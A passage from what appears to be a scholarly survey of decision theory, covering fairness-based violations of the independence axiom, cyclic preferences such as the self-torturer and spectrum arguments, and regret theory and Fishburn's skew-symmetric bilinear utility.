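John Broome defended independence by arguing that unfair treatment harms the person who suffers it, and so belongs in the description of what happens to them. Suppose that being passed over without a chance lowers Bob's utility by 0.2. Giving the kidney to Ann then has a total utility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the toss has a total of 1. The planner can prefer the toss, satisfy independence and still add up utilities. This redescription stays within Broome's own limit on redescribing outcomes, because most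 people can accept that it is rational to care about unfairness.

But it has problems that don't arise with regret. The axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes. If "Ann gets the kidney by winning a fair toss" is an outcome, there must be a lottery that yields it with certainty. Yet if Ann was certain to get the kidney, the toss wasn't fair. We could ask the planner to rank such impossible lotteries anyway, but it is hard to see what would make one ranking more reasonable than another.

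It also matters whether unfairness is bad for the person treated unfairly. If Bob doesn't mind being passed over, or never finds out, his preferences may not reflect any harm. Broome can avoid this problem by replacing preferences with what is good for people, so that unfair treatment can be bad for Bob whatever he thinks of it. Others may think that fairness is valuable without being good for anyone. If so, counting fairness as part of the outcome preserves independence but violates the Pareto principle, because the planner will sometimes prefer the fairer of two options even though everyone is indifferent between them.

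Epstein and Segal's theory faces the same difficulty. An official might give the kidney to whichever patient he happens to like, and be equally likely to favour either. Ann and Bob would then each have an even chance, so both the official and the coin would have a value of 1 + k/4. Many people would still say that the coin is fairer. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their theory uses only information about how individuals rank the options. Their function captures the value of equal chances, which is only one part of fairness.

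### Why not toss again?

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. The planner can now give Ann the kidney or toss again. Before the toss, they thought that tossing was better than giving it to Ann. If they still think so, they will toss again, and they will have the same reason to do so after every toss, so neither Ann nor Bob will ever get the kidney.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers this objection with an example. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. After the toss, the losing child points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to the other child, and asks her to toss again. Most mothers would refuse, telling him that he has had his chance.

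The welfare function above gives the same answer if we apply it to the whole procedure. Suppose we plan to give Bob the kidney if he wins the first toss, but to toss again if Ann wins. Bob's overall chance is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and Ann's is 1/4. This plan's value is 1 + 3k/16, which is less than the 1 + k/4 of a single toss. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise explain that a second toss would undo the equal chances the first one gave, so a planner who cares about equal chances has a reason to stick to the result. They also mention another possible explanation, that the winner now owns the good and the loser has no claim left.

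So the planner has to take into account what could have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Epstein and Segal do this by changing the welfare function after the toss, giving less weight to people who had better prospects in the branch that didn't occur. In their numerical example, there are two people, one indivisible unit of health worth 10 to either of them, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to each person, and two units are worth 3. Social welfare is the product of their expected utilities, e₁ × e₂. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and social welfare is 49.

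Suppose Ann wins the health. If the planner now reapplies the original formula, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so a planner who ignores the past would compensate Bob. But a policy of doing this whenever Ann wins would lower her expected utility to 6 and raise Bob's only to 7.5, for a social welfare of 6 × 7.5 = 45. A planner who honours the toss has to leave Bob without health and with only half the money, which is harder to defend than denying a child a second chance at a treat.

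Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Suppose the army needs one of two people, who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other has blue. If the rule is to draft the green-eyed person, chance has already selected the recruit at birth. Epstein and Segal reply that, under their theory, the planner should hold a draft lottery only if indifferent about whom to draft. If both people have already had a fair chance in nature's lottery, the planner needn't be indifferent, and another lottery may make things worse.

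This reply is consistent, but its verdicts can depend on when we start counting chances. Epstein and Segal imagine that surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost. Bob's kidneys have failed and Ann's are healthy, and the planner could toss a coin to decide whether to force Ann to swap with him. If we start counting before either was born, they have already had equal chances of healthy kidneys, and forcing another lottery on them would reduce social welfare. If we start now, the same function gives leaving things alone a value of 1 and the forced lottery a value of 1 + k/4. The theory leaves the starting point open, so it can't by itself rule out the forced lottery. Harsanyi's sum doesn't rule it out either, since it gives both policies the same value.

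### Equal chances and equal results

A fair toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances, but the result is always unequal. If a lottery instead gives a kidney to both of them on heads and to neither on tails, each person still has an even chance, but they always end up equal.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair toss | Ann gets a kidney | Bob gets a kidney |
| Both or neither | both get a kidney | neither gets a kidney |

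Since Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 1/2 in both cases, Epstein and Segal's function doesn't distinguish between the two lotteries. Someone who cares about equal results would prefer the both-or-neither lottery. They can get this ranking from the same formula by using it in a different order. They first calculate u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂ for each possible result, using the utilities that people actually end up with, and then take the average:

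| | Ann outright | Fair toss | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula applied to people's expected utilities | 1 | 1 + k/4 | 1 + k/4 |
| Average of the formula over results | 1 | 1 | 1 + k/2 |

A planner who averages over results satisfies independence, because they maximise the expected value of a social utility function. But they see no advantage in a fair toss, and they violate the Pareto principle, since Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the toss and the both-or-neither lottery and the planner is not. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine 2010) proves general theorems about this conflict. It shows that several well-known economic models of how people care about others' payoffs cannot represent a preference for equal chances if we extend them to lotteries by expected utility theory.

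Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that we shouldn't always defer to unanimous preferences about risky options. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two lotteries only because neither knows who would win the toss. The planner doesn't know either, but does know that the toss will give one of them a kidney and leave the other without, so a planner who cares about inequality can be sure that the toss will produce it. But the both-or-neither lottery may leave both of them without, and some people would rather make sure that at least one person gets a kidney.

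We can care about both chances and results. If we average the last two rows of the table, the toss is worth 1 + k/8 and the both-or-neither lottery 1 + 3k/8. Many people would rank the three options this way, but the ranking violates both independence and the Pareto principle. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connects such disagreements to whether we judge welfare before or after the uncertainty resolves. He proves that a linearity condition, which we can read as requiring the timing to make no difference, implies utilitarianism if we also accept a version of the Pareto principle. Anyone who prefers the toss or the both-or-neither lottery has to accept that timing matters.

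### From a society to a single agent

If Diamond is right, a rational individual may violate independence in at least one kind of case. Machina's mother is a single agent who prefers a fair procedure for deciding which of her children gets the treat. If we describe outcomes only by who gets the treat, her preferences violate the axiom. The same is true of any agent who cares in this way about how chances are distributed among other people.

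The argument is much harder to extend to someone choosing only for themselves. A person who likes apples and oranges equally has no reason of fairness to randomise between them. Epstein and Segal's preference for randomisation requires one person who prefers X and another who prefers Y, so it never applies to a society of one. In such a society, the Pareto principle makes the planner's ranking the same as the individual's, which is assumed to satisfy independence.

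*Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) does apply the mathematics of mixture symmetry to individual choice. But part of its motivation is experimental evidence about how people choose, which doesn't show that these choices are rational.

We could try to transfer the argument itself by finding competing claimants within a single person. The utility functions in the multi-utility theory's committee are candidates. The home buyer torn between space and location has two functions, which give the country house 10 and 2, the flat 2 and 10, and a coin toss between them 6 and 6. Epstein and Segal's formula gives the toss 12 + 36k and each home 12 + 20k, so the buyer should prefer to toss a coin. On the multi-utility theory, the buyer has no preference between the toss and either home. To justify the stronger conclusion, we would need to explain how a way of weighing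 space against location could be treated unfairly. This is easy if the two functions belong to a couple buying a home together, but much harder if they belong to one person.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest a different link. They think that chances can be valuable in themselves and have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. A planner with this attitude wants to even out chances across people. An individual might similarly want to even them out across the possible states of the world, and tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn does this. The two cases are similar, but the individual needs a reason to value the known chance that doesn't depend on anyone's claim to be treated fairly.

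The parallel also fails once the first piece of uncertainty resolves. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that the planner should stick to the toss because it has already given people something of value. They don't think this defence works for people who make Ellsberg's or Allais's choices, whose preferences may reasonably change as they learn more. Epstein and Segal likewise find the argument for honouring past chances much stronger for a society than for an individual.

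Some people who violate independence in their own choices have a reason to avoid coin tosses. Doody shows in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that under Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person who is indifferent between two options will often think it worse to toss a coin between them than to take one outright. Suppose that the person's risk function is r(p) = p², and the options are a sure prize with a utility of 1/4 and an even chance of a utility of 0 or 1. Both have a risk-weighted value of 0.25, but a coin toss between them has a value of 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19. This person violates independence in the opposite direction from Diamond's planner, so the argument from fairness can't support their preferences.

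For the argument to carry over to one person's choices, we would have to show that a person can rationally care about features of a lottery other than its possible outcomes. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes people whose attitudes to uncertain prospects help define their ends from people who value prospects only as a means to outcomes. Someone in the first group might want a guaranteed minimum for its own sake, much as the planner wants Bob to have had a chance. Bob's chance matters because he has a claim to the kidney, but a person choosing between Allais's lotteries has no claim against themselves, so the value of the guarantee would need another explanation.

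## Arguments that rational preferences can run in a circle

Someone whose preferences run in a circle can't rank their options from best to worst, whereas Diamond's planner and Buchak's cautious gambler still can, even though they violate independence.

In a strict cycle, a person strictly prefers each option in a series to the next one, and strictly prefers the last to the first. The shortest such cycle has three options: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. If these are the only options, the person will prefer another option to whichever one they pick. The usual advice, to choose something that is not worse than any alternative, rules out all three.

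### Lumps of sugar

The coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one has a milder problem. Only her indifference is intransitive. Her strict preferences don't form a cycle, so she can just take three lumps.

In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) study a formula that fits her preferences. A person prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y) + σ(Y), where σ(Y) is a threshold that the difference in utility must exceed. If each lump adds 1 to the utility of her coffee and the threshold is 1.5, she prefers one cup to another only when it has at least two more lumps. Strict preferences that follow this formula are always transitive, because if two differences each exceed the threshold, their sum does too.

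A small change to the story produces a strict cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the coffee drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, so she prefers the cup with less whenever she can't taste the difference. She then prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Manzini and Mariotti think a simple principle rules this out. If you prefer a to b and c to d, you should prefer keeping open a choice between a and c to keeping open a choice between b and d. The coffee drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, so she should prefer a choice between one and two to a choice between two and three. She also prefers three lumps to one, so she should prefer a choice between one, two and three to a choice between two, three and one, even though both choices offer the same three cups.

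They defend the principle by pointing out that whatever you pick in the second choice, you could have picked something better in the first. Someone who accepts cycles can grant this and still reject the principle. Whichever cup the coffee drinker takes, she prefers another cup on the same menu, but this doesn't make the menu better than itself.

### A vote among criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that utility theory can't describe many people's actual preferences, because those preferences aren't transitive. One way for a cycle to arise is by comparing options on several criteria. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, credits the idea to May and illustrates it with three universities:

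| | Research | Teaching | External impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The argument has two premises:

1. The three criteria are about equally important.
2. If so, it is reasonable to prefer whichever of two universities ranks higher on most criteria.

A ranks above B on research and impact, B ranks above C on research and teaching, and C ranks above A on teaching and impact. The first option in each pair wins on two of the three criteria, so it is reasonable to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each criterion on its own gives a transitive ranking.

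This is Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result about voting rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. No such rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how the individuals rank that pair, and avoid making one individual a dictator. The theorem doesn't depend on the rankings belonging to different people, so it also applies to one person who is combining several criteria and has only a ranking of the options on each.

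But a single person can often do something that Arrow thought made no sense for a society, which is to compare the size of an advantage on one criterion with the size of a disadvantage on another. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity* (2022), gives scores to three imaginary philosophers:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

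Majority rule again produces a cycle, in which Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi and Fumi beats Dina. But Fumi beats Dina only by small margins in elegance and funniness, while Dina's work is much deeper. Adding up the scores gives Dina 11, Ellie 7 and Fumi 3, which removes the cycle. Muñoz uses majority rule only to show how cycles could arise, and doesn't recommend it.

We don't have to use majority rule even when we can't weigh advantages on different criteria against each other, though it is more appealing then. The multi-utility theory described earlier ranks one option above another only if no utility function ranks them the opposite way. If we treat the three criteria in the same way, the three universities are unranked and there is no cycle. The second premise therefore needs a further defence that explains why a majority of criteria is enough.

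Manzini and Mariotti mention a more natural procedure that also leads to a cycle. Someone judges policies by fairness, and turns to efficiency only when fairness doesn't decide between them. Suppose that a is fairer than c, while b can't be ranked against either on fairness. If c is more efficient than b, and b is more efficient than a, the person prefers c to b, b to a and a to c. Neither criterion is odd, but the preferences form a cycle because efficiency decides the first two comparisons and fairness decides the third.

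### The self-torturer

The best-known example of a cycle in one person's preferences comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who published it in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man carries a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one, and each time he does so he receives $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He has tried out all the settings beforehand, so he knows what he is getting into. The argument that his preferences are cyclic goes like this:

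1. He can't feel any difference between adjacent settings.
2. So he prefers each setting to the one below it, because it feels no worse and brings him another $10,000.
3. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that, as White (2017) puts the case, he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off.

So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that this description contradicts itself. Suppose the man records how he feels many times at each setting, using labels such as "no discomfort" and "great pain". Two settings feel the same if he uses each label equally often at both. If every setting felt the same as the next, 1,000 would feel the same as 0, so at least one step must change how he feels. This doesn't require unusually fine perception. A meter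 that shows only whole kilovolts doesn't register most small increases in voltage, but one of them changes the display from 0 to 1.

Voorhoeve and Binmore allow that he might still fail to tell any two neighbouring settings apart when he switches back and forth between them, perhaps because his memory of the first blends into his experience of the second. But he has to live with the pain, so what matters is how each setting feels, not whether he can detect the change.

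Erik Carlson therefore revised the case in 1996. In his version, some steps hurt very slightly more, but the $10,000 always seems worth it. This avoids the contradiction. But if the extra pain from each step had a fixed cost in money, the 1,000 steps would cost at least $10 million in total, since the man would pay that much to undo them. At least one step would then cost $10,000 or more. Anyone who thinks that every step is worth taking must deny that the costs add up this way.

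Voorhoeve and Binmore think people find every step attractive because they use a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. When two options are similar in one respect but not in another, people ignore the first respect and decide by the second. Suppose an employer thinks intelligence matters most, but treats scores that differ by only one point as similar:

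| | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant X | 2 | 6 |
| Applicant Y | 3 | 4 |
| Applicant Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer goes by experience and prefers X. The employer prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But Z is clearly more intelligent than X, so the employer goes by intelligence and prefers Z to X, even though X clearly has more experience. Likewise, the self-torturer ignores pain when he compares any two neighbouring settings, but treats it as decisive when he compares the first setting with the last.

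The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm. To avoid it here, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the self-torturer imagine himself at 0 and put a price on moving to each other setting. He might value a move to 11 at $60,000, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid a move to 749. Every setting then has a dollar value, so the ranking is transitive.

Any method that gives each setting a number will produce a transitive ranking, so this result can't by itself show that the original preferences were mistaken. The better reason to distrust them is that someone using the shortcut never considers whether the extra pain is worth $10,000. This criticism doesn't apply to someone who considers that at each step and still wants to go on.

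Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman see the puzzle as a problem about vague goals. The man wants a life without serious pain, and no single turn of the dial deprives him of one, although a long series of turns does. On their view, he can rationally keep his preferences about the individual steps as long as he stops at some acceptable point. Chrisoula Andreou uses the self-torturer as a model of procrastination. A student may prefer each evening off to an evening of work on a thesis and see no clear best time to start, but end up regretting that the thesis was never finished.

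In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), Duncan MacIntosh discusses Andreou's account and argues that it isn't irrational to have cyclic preferences or to choose on the basis of them. He concludes that if the self-torturer's preferences really are cyclic, he should go all the way to 1,000. This conclusion is consistent, since each step is better than the only alternative available at the time. But the man would end up at a setting he would pay $10 million to escape. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a person can rationally have all these preferences, but it doesn't follow that the person should act on each one.

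### From agony to a mild ache

Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the transitivity of better than* (1998), and Larry Temkin, in several works from 1987 on, argue that even "better than" isn't transitive. Their examples are known as spectrum arguments. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one of Rachels's versions, with 26 possible lives of equal length:

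- Life A contains one year of excruciating agony.
- Life B contains two years of slightly less intense pain.
- Life C contains four years of pain slightly less intense than that.
- The series continues in the same way until life Z, which contains about 34 million years of mild discomfort, like that of a hangnail.

The rest of each life is neutral, perhaps because the person is unconscious. The argument has two premises:

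1. Each life is worse than the one before, because doubling the length of a pain matters more than making it slightly less intense.
2. Life A is worse than life Z, because no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as a year of agony.

If "worse than" were transitive, the first premise would imply that Z is worse than A. Unlike the original self-torturer case, this argument doesn't depend on differences that nobody can feel.

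In his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin defends judgments like the first premise. For example, it seems better to treat a large group of cancer patients than a much smaller group who would each benefit slightly more. He thinks such trade-offs are appropriate when the benefits or harms are fairly close in size, but not when one is enormous and the other trivial.

He thinks the circle arises because the factors relevant to a comparison, or their importance, depend on what we are comparing. Length matters a lot when we compare A with B, but hardly at all when we compare A with Z. He contrasts this with the view that each outcome has a fixed amount of value that depends only on what the outcome is like. If we could represent those amounts by numbers and rank outcomes by them, "better than" would have to be transitive.

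The same diagnosis fits a cycle that involves no small steps. Many people think that morality is about making people happy, and not about making happy people. They may accept that one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, where only people who exist in both worlds count. Muñoz applies this principle to three worlds:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
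| Alan | 10 | 5 | doesn't exist |
| Betty | doesn't exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | doesn't exist | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and A is better for him, so A is better than B. B is better than C because of Betty, and C is better than A because of Chico. Alan's welfare matters when we compare A with B, but not A with C. A critic can treat the cycle as a reason to reject the principle, which gives no weight to Betty's very happy life when it ranks A above B.

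Muñoz argues that a cycle can arise even if each outcome's value stays the same whatever the alternatives, because that value can have several parts. He imagines 100 populations, each ten times as large as the one before. The quality of life falls from 100 in the first to 1 in the last. Each population has two fixed scores, one for quality of life and one for total welfare. If two populations differ by at least 99 points in quality, the one with the higher quality is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Each population is then better than the one before, but the first is better than the last.

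Muñoz admits that these rules are simplistic, and the exact cut-off has a strange result. The 99th population, with a quality of 2, is better than the first, but the 100th, with a quality of 1, is worse than the first. Like the employer's shortcut, his rule ignores differences in quality unless they are large enough. Muñoz offers the rule as a possible account of what makes outcomes better, whereas Voorhoeve and Binmore regard the shortcut as a source of mistakes. The cycle has the same form in both cases, so we can't tell from the form alone whether someone has made an error.

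### Is "better than" transitive by definition?

John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. If one building is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third, and in his view "better" works the same way. Nebel reports Temkin's reply that one sense of "better" may be transitive by definition, but that another sense, which matters for what we have reason to prefer, need not be.

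In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield invents the word "ertnog". One thing is "more ertnog" than another if it is taller by at least two inches, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Take three objects that are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. So a relation can have the grammar of a comparative without being transitive. Broome could answer that this isn't a real comparative, because nothing has a degree of ertnogness. But he would then need to show that goodness comes in degrees of the right kind, which Temkin disputes.

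Nebel starts from the principle that if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad too, and he doesn't assume transitivity. He then constructs a new series of lives that combine pain and pleasure. The first life contains a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long, and the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long. The last life contains about 34 million years of mild discomfort and three years of ecstasy.

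Anyone who accepts Rachels's premises should think that each of these lives is worse than the one before, since the pain doubles in length and the pleasure halves. They should also think that the first life is bad and the last is good, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for the agony and no amount of mild discomfort outweighs the ecstasy. But if the first life is bad and the second is worse, the second is bad. By the same reasoning, every later life is bad, including the last. A defender of cycles must therefore give up Nebel's principle or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

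Temkin has an example that seems to count against principles of this kind. Suppose someone's head repeatedly gains many hairs, while the distribution of hair becomes slightly less even each time. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but it could end up with a large bald spot and so not count as hairy at all. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because if the number of hairs can outweigh a less even distribution when we compare heads, it should also be able to do so when we ask whether a head is hairy.

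Nebel's argument is a serious challenge to defenders of cycles, but it doesn't show which of Rachels's premises is false. He suspects that the first is, and that we accept it for the same reason we accept the steps of a sorites argument. A slight change in intensity never seems to outweigh a large change in length, but many slight changes add up to the difference between agony and a hangnail. On this view, doubling the length of the pain doesn't always make the life worse, although we may never be able to say where it fails to. He leaves open the other possibility, that 34 million years of mild discomfort would be worse than a year of agony, but finds it hard to accept.

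Others try to break the cycle by saying that some neighbouring lives are on a par. Nebel thinks this fails in his combined series, because a bad life can't be on a par with one that isn't bad. That premise is close to Strong Monotonicity, the principle Dorr and colleagues used to argue against gaps, so anyone who believes in gaps has reason to resist it.

Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other judgments many of us hold firmly. Most of Temkin's examples still don't incline Kagan to give up transitivity, though he finds one involving infinity troubling.

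### From value to preference

Rachels and Temkin's conclusion is about which lives are better, whereas Quinn's puzzle is about what one man prefers. A cycle of one kind doesn't imply a cycle of the other. The coffee drinker's preferences may run in a circle although the three cups can be ranked by how healthy or enjoyable they are. Even if the 26 lives did form a cycle of value, a person could have transitive preferences among them, perhaps because they cared only about avoiding agony.

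Temkin suggests that one outcome is better than another if and only if we have most reason to prefer it. On this account, a cycle of value would give us reason to have cyclic preferences. Someone who thinks that rationality always forbids such preferences would then have to say that rationality can require us to ignore what we have most reason to prefer.

Broome's point about comparatives doesn't show that cyclic preferences are irrational, because "prefer" is a verb rather than a comparative. The point would apply to preferences if they were judgments about what is better, or if, as Dorr and colleagues claim, preferring one thing to another is just liking it more. But on the second view nobody could have cyclic preferences, so a norm of rationality would have nothing to forbid.

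Nebel's principle has a more direct counterpart for attitudes. He thinks nobody could want x, prefer y to x, and yet not want y. If he is right, a person who wants one option in a cycle must want all of them. This limits cyclic preferences but doesn't rule them out, and Nebel accepts that people often have non-transitive preferences. The self-torturer could want some relief from poverty at every setting and still prefer each setting to the one below. To show that he is irrational, a defender of transitivity needs a different kind of argument, such as one about what the self-torturer could lose by acting on his preferences.

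## Theories of choice with non-transitive preferences

The two best-known theories for people with cyclic preferences assign each pair of options a number for how strongly the person favours one over the other. Regret theory derives this number by comparing the two options' outcomes in each state of the world, while Peter Fishburn's theory compares two lotteries as wholes.

### Regret theory

David Bell published a version of regret theory in 1982, as did the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell suggests that money may not fully describe an outcome, because people also care about regret.

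To compare two acts, f and g, the person goes through the states one at a time. In each state s they give a score, ψ(f(s), g(s)), to getting f's payoff rather than g's. They then average the scores, using the states' probabilities:

f ≻ g exactly when p₁ψ(f(1), g(1)) + … + pₙψ(f(n), g(n)) > 0.

Swapping the two payoffs reverses the sign of the score, so ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). If ψ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility theory. In regret theory, one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. In the version of Bell's formula that Koch and colleagues apply to the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles, with a regret parameter of 0.003, a difference of $1,000 gets a score of about 1,020 and a difference of $3,000 gets about 11,100.

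This is enough to produce a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| b | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| c | $3 | $1 | $2 |

Suppose a difference of d dollars gets a score of d³. Act a pays $2 more than b in state 3 and $1 less in each of the other states, so a beats b by 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. Likewise, b beats c by 6 and c beats a by 6, even though all three acts offer the same chances of the same amounts. If differences counted in proportion to their size, each sum would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the person would be indifferent. If large differences counted less than proportionally, the cycle would run the other way, as it does under majority rule, because b pays more than a in two of the three states.

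The cube example generalizes to any outcomes x, y and z in place of $1, $2 and $3. The totals for a against b, b against c and c against a all equal ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) + ψ(z, x), so the three acts form a cycle unless this sum is zero. If it is zero for all outcomes, we can fix an outcome o and define u(x) as ψ(x, o), which gives ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). So a regret theory that adds up scores in this way is transitive only if it is expected utility theory, which agrees with a result that Lavalle and Fishburn (1987) report.

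In 2011 Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal stated a similar theorem for a wider class of regret theories, including some that don't simply average the scores. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found counterexamples to another proposition in the 2011 paper, that any transitive and continuous regret-based preference treats acts with the same distribution as equally good. The short argument above doesn't use that proposition.

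### What state-by-state comparison keeps and loses

Regret theory gives up transitivity but satisfies the sure-thing principle in comparisons of two acts. A state in which both acts pay the same doesn't affect the comparison, whatever the shared payoff is. With Savage's tickets, the theory therefore ranks the options the same way in both Allais choices. Someone who picks L₂ or L₄ and draws ticket 1 would have won $1 million with the alternative, so the regret is the same in both cases. The theory allows the usual Allais choices only if the draws are arranged differently, for example with a separate draw for each lottery. Anyone who still makes those choices after studying Savage's table needs a justification other than regret theory.

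The theory also violates stochastic dominance, a principle that even Allais accepted. If every payoff of act a is reduced by ten cents and payoff differences are cubed, the person still prefers a to b, by 1.9³ − 2 × 1.1³, or about 4.2, even though b now stochastically dominates a. The person would still prefer a if it paid up to about 32 cents less in every state.

Koch and colleagues discuss a grimmer example, from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, of how comparing options state by state can go wrong. Someone has to choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a one-in-six chance of death and the other with a one-in-seven chance. Suppose their utility function counts only cases where they would survive one game but not the other, and gives half as much credit when the safer game is the one they would survive. This function recommends the more dangerous game.

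Koch and colleagues reply that a choice with the same numbers can make sense in other cases. Suppose one in six arrestees would be rearrested if released without bail and one in seven if a judge demanded cash bail. A judge might care more about the rearrests that bail causes than about those it prevents, and so release people without bail even though slightly more of them would be rearrested. But the judge has a reason to treat the two decisions differently, because demanding cash is coercive, and there is no similar difference between a and b.

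### Fishburn's pairwise utility

Fishburn, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, introduced skew-symmetric bilinear utility in 1982. It uses a function φ(p, q) on pairs of lotteries, which is positive when the person prefers p to q, negative when they prefer q to p, and zero when they are indifferent. The name refers to two conditions:

- Skew-symmetry: φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q).
- Bilinearity: the score of a mixture is the average of its parts' scores. For example, φ(½p + ½r, q) = ½φ(p, q) + ½φ(r, q).

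We can therefore calculate φ for any two lotteries from its values for pairs of outcomes. If we draw one outcome from p and, independently, one from q, then φ(p, q) is the expected value of φ for the pair we draw.

Expected utility theory is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p, so φ(p, q) is positive exactly when p has the higher expected utility. In this case, the values of φ around any circle of options add up to zero. For the traveller choosing between cities, φ(Cardiff, Bangkok) = 1/4, φ(Bangkok, Amsterdam) = 3/4 and φ(Amsterdam, Cardiff) = −1. Fishburn drops this requirement, so all three values could be 1, which would make the traveller's preferences cyclic. *SSB utility theory* (1984) explains that his theory drops transitivity and independence but keeps continuity, and that φ is unique except for its unit.

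Cycles can arise even when nobody would dispute the ranking of the outcomes. Suppose a person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more. In Fishburn's terms, φ(x, y) is 1 when x is the larger sum and −1 when it is the smaller. Now take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

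Each pays $5 on average. If we draw independently from A and B, A pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. The same is true of B against C, and of C against A.

This theory treats the three acts in the regret example as the same lottery, so it can't produce a cycle among them. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) combines the two approaches by applying φ to the lotteries that two acts yield in each state and then averaging over the states. When each act yields a definite outcome in every state, this average is the regret formula above.

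In Fishburn's original theory, a person with a cycle always violates independence as well. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and each of the three preferences has a strength of 1. Now mix A and B with an equal chance of C:

φ(½A + ½C, ½B + ½C) = ¼[φ(A, B) + φ(A, C) + φ(C, B) + φ(C, C)] = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼.

So the person prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A, because B does well against the chance of C in the other lottery and A does badly against it. The same reversal occurs in any cycle of three if the shared chance of C is large enough.

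However, a person can violate independence in this theory without having cyclic preferences. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) uses the name weighted linear utility for one transitive version, in which φ(p, q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p) and w is always positive. The person then prefers the lottery with the higher ratio of u to w, so their preferences are transitive.

### Choosing when every option loses

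Assigning a number to each pair of options doesn't determine what to choose when preferences form a cycle. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe the worry that someone with cyclic preferences over A, B and C will be "frozen" when choosing among them, and so may well re-examine their preferences and get rid of the cycle. But someone who keeps the cycle after re-examining their preferences still has to choose.

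Fishburn and Irving LaValle proposed adding lotteries over the options to the menu. *Context Dependent Choice Nonlinear and Nontransitive* (1988) compares this to mixed strategies in game theory, where a player randomises between moves. Suppose again that all three preferences in the cycle have a strength of 1, and let M be an equal chance of A, B or C. Then

φ(M, A) = ⅓[φ(A, A) + φ(B, A) + φ(C, A)] = ⅓(0 − 1 + 1) = 0.

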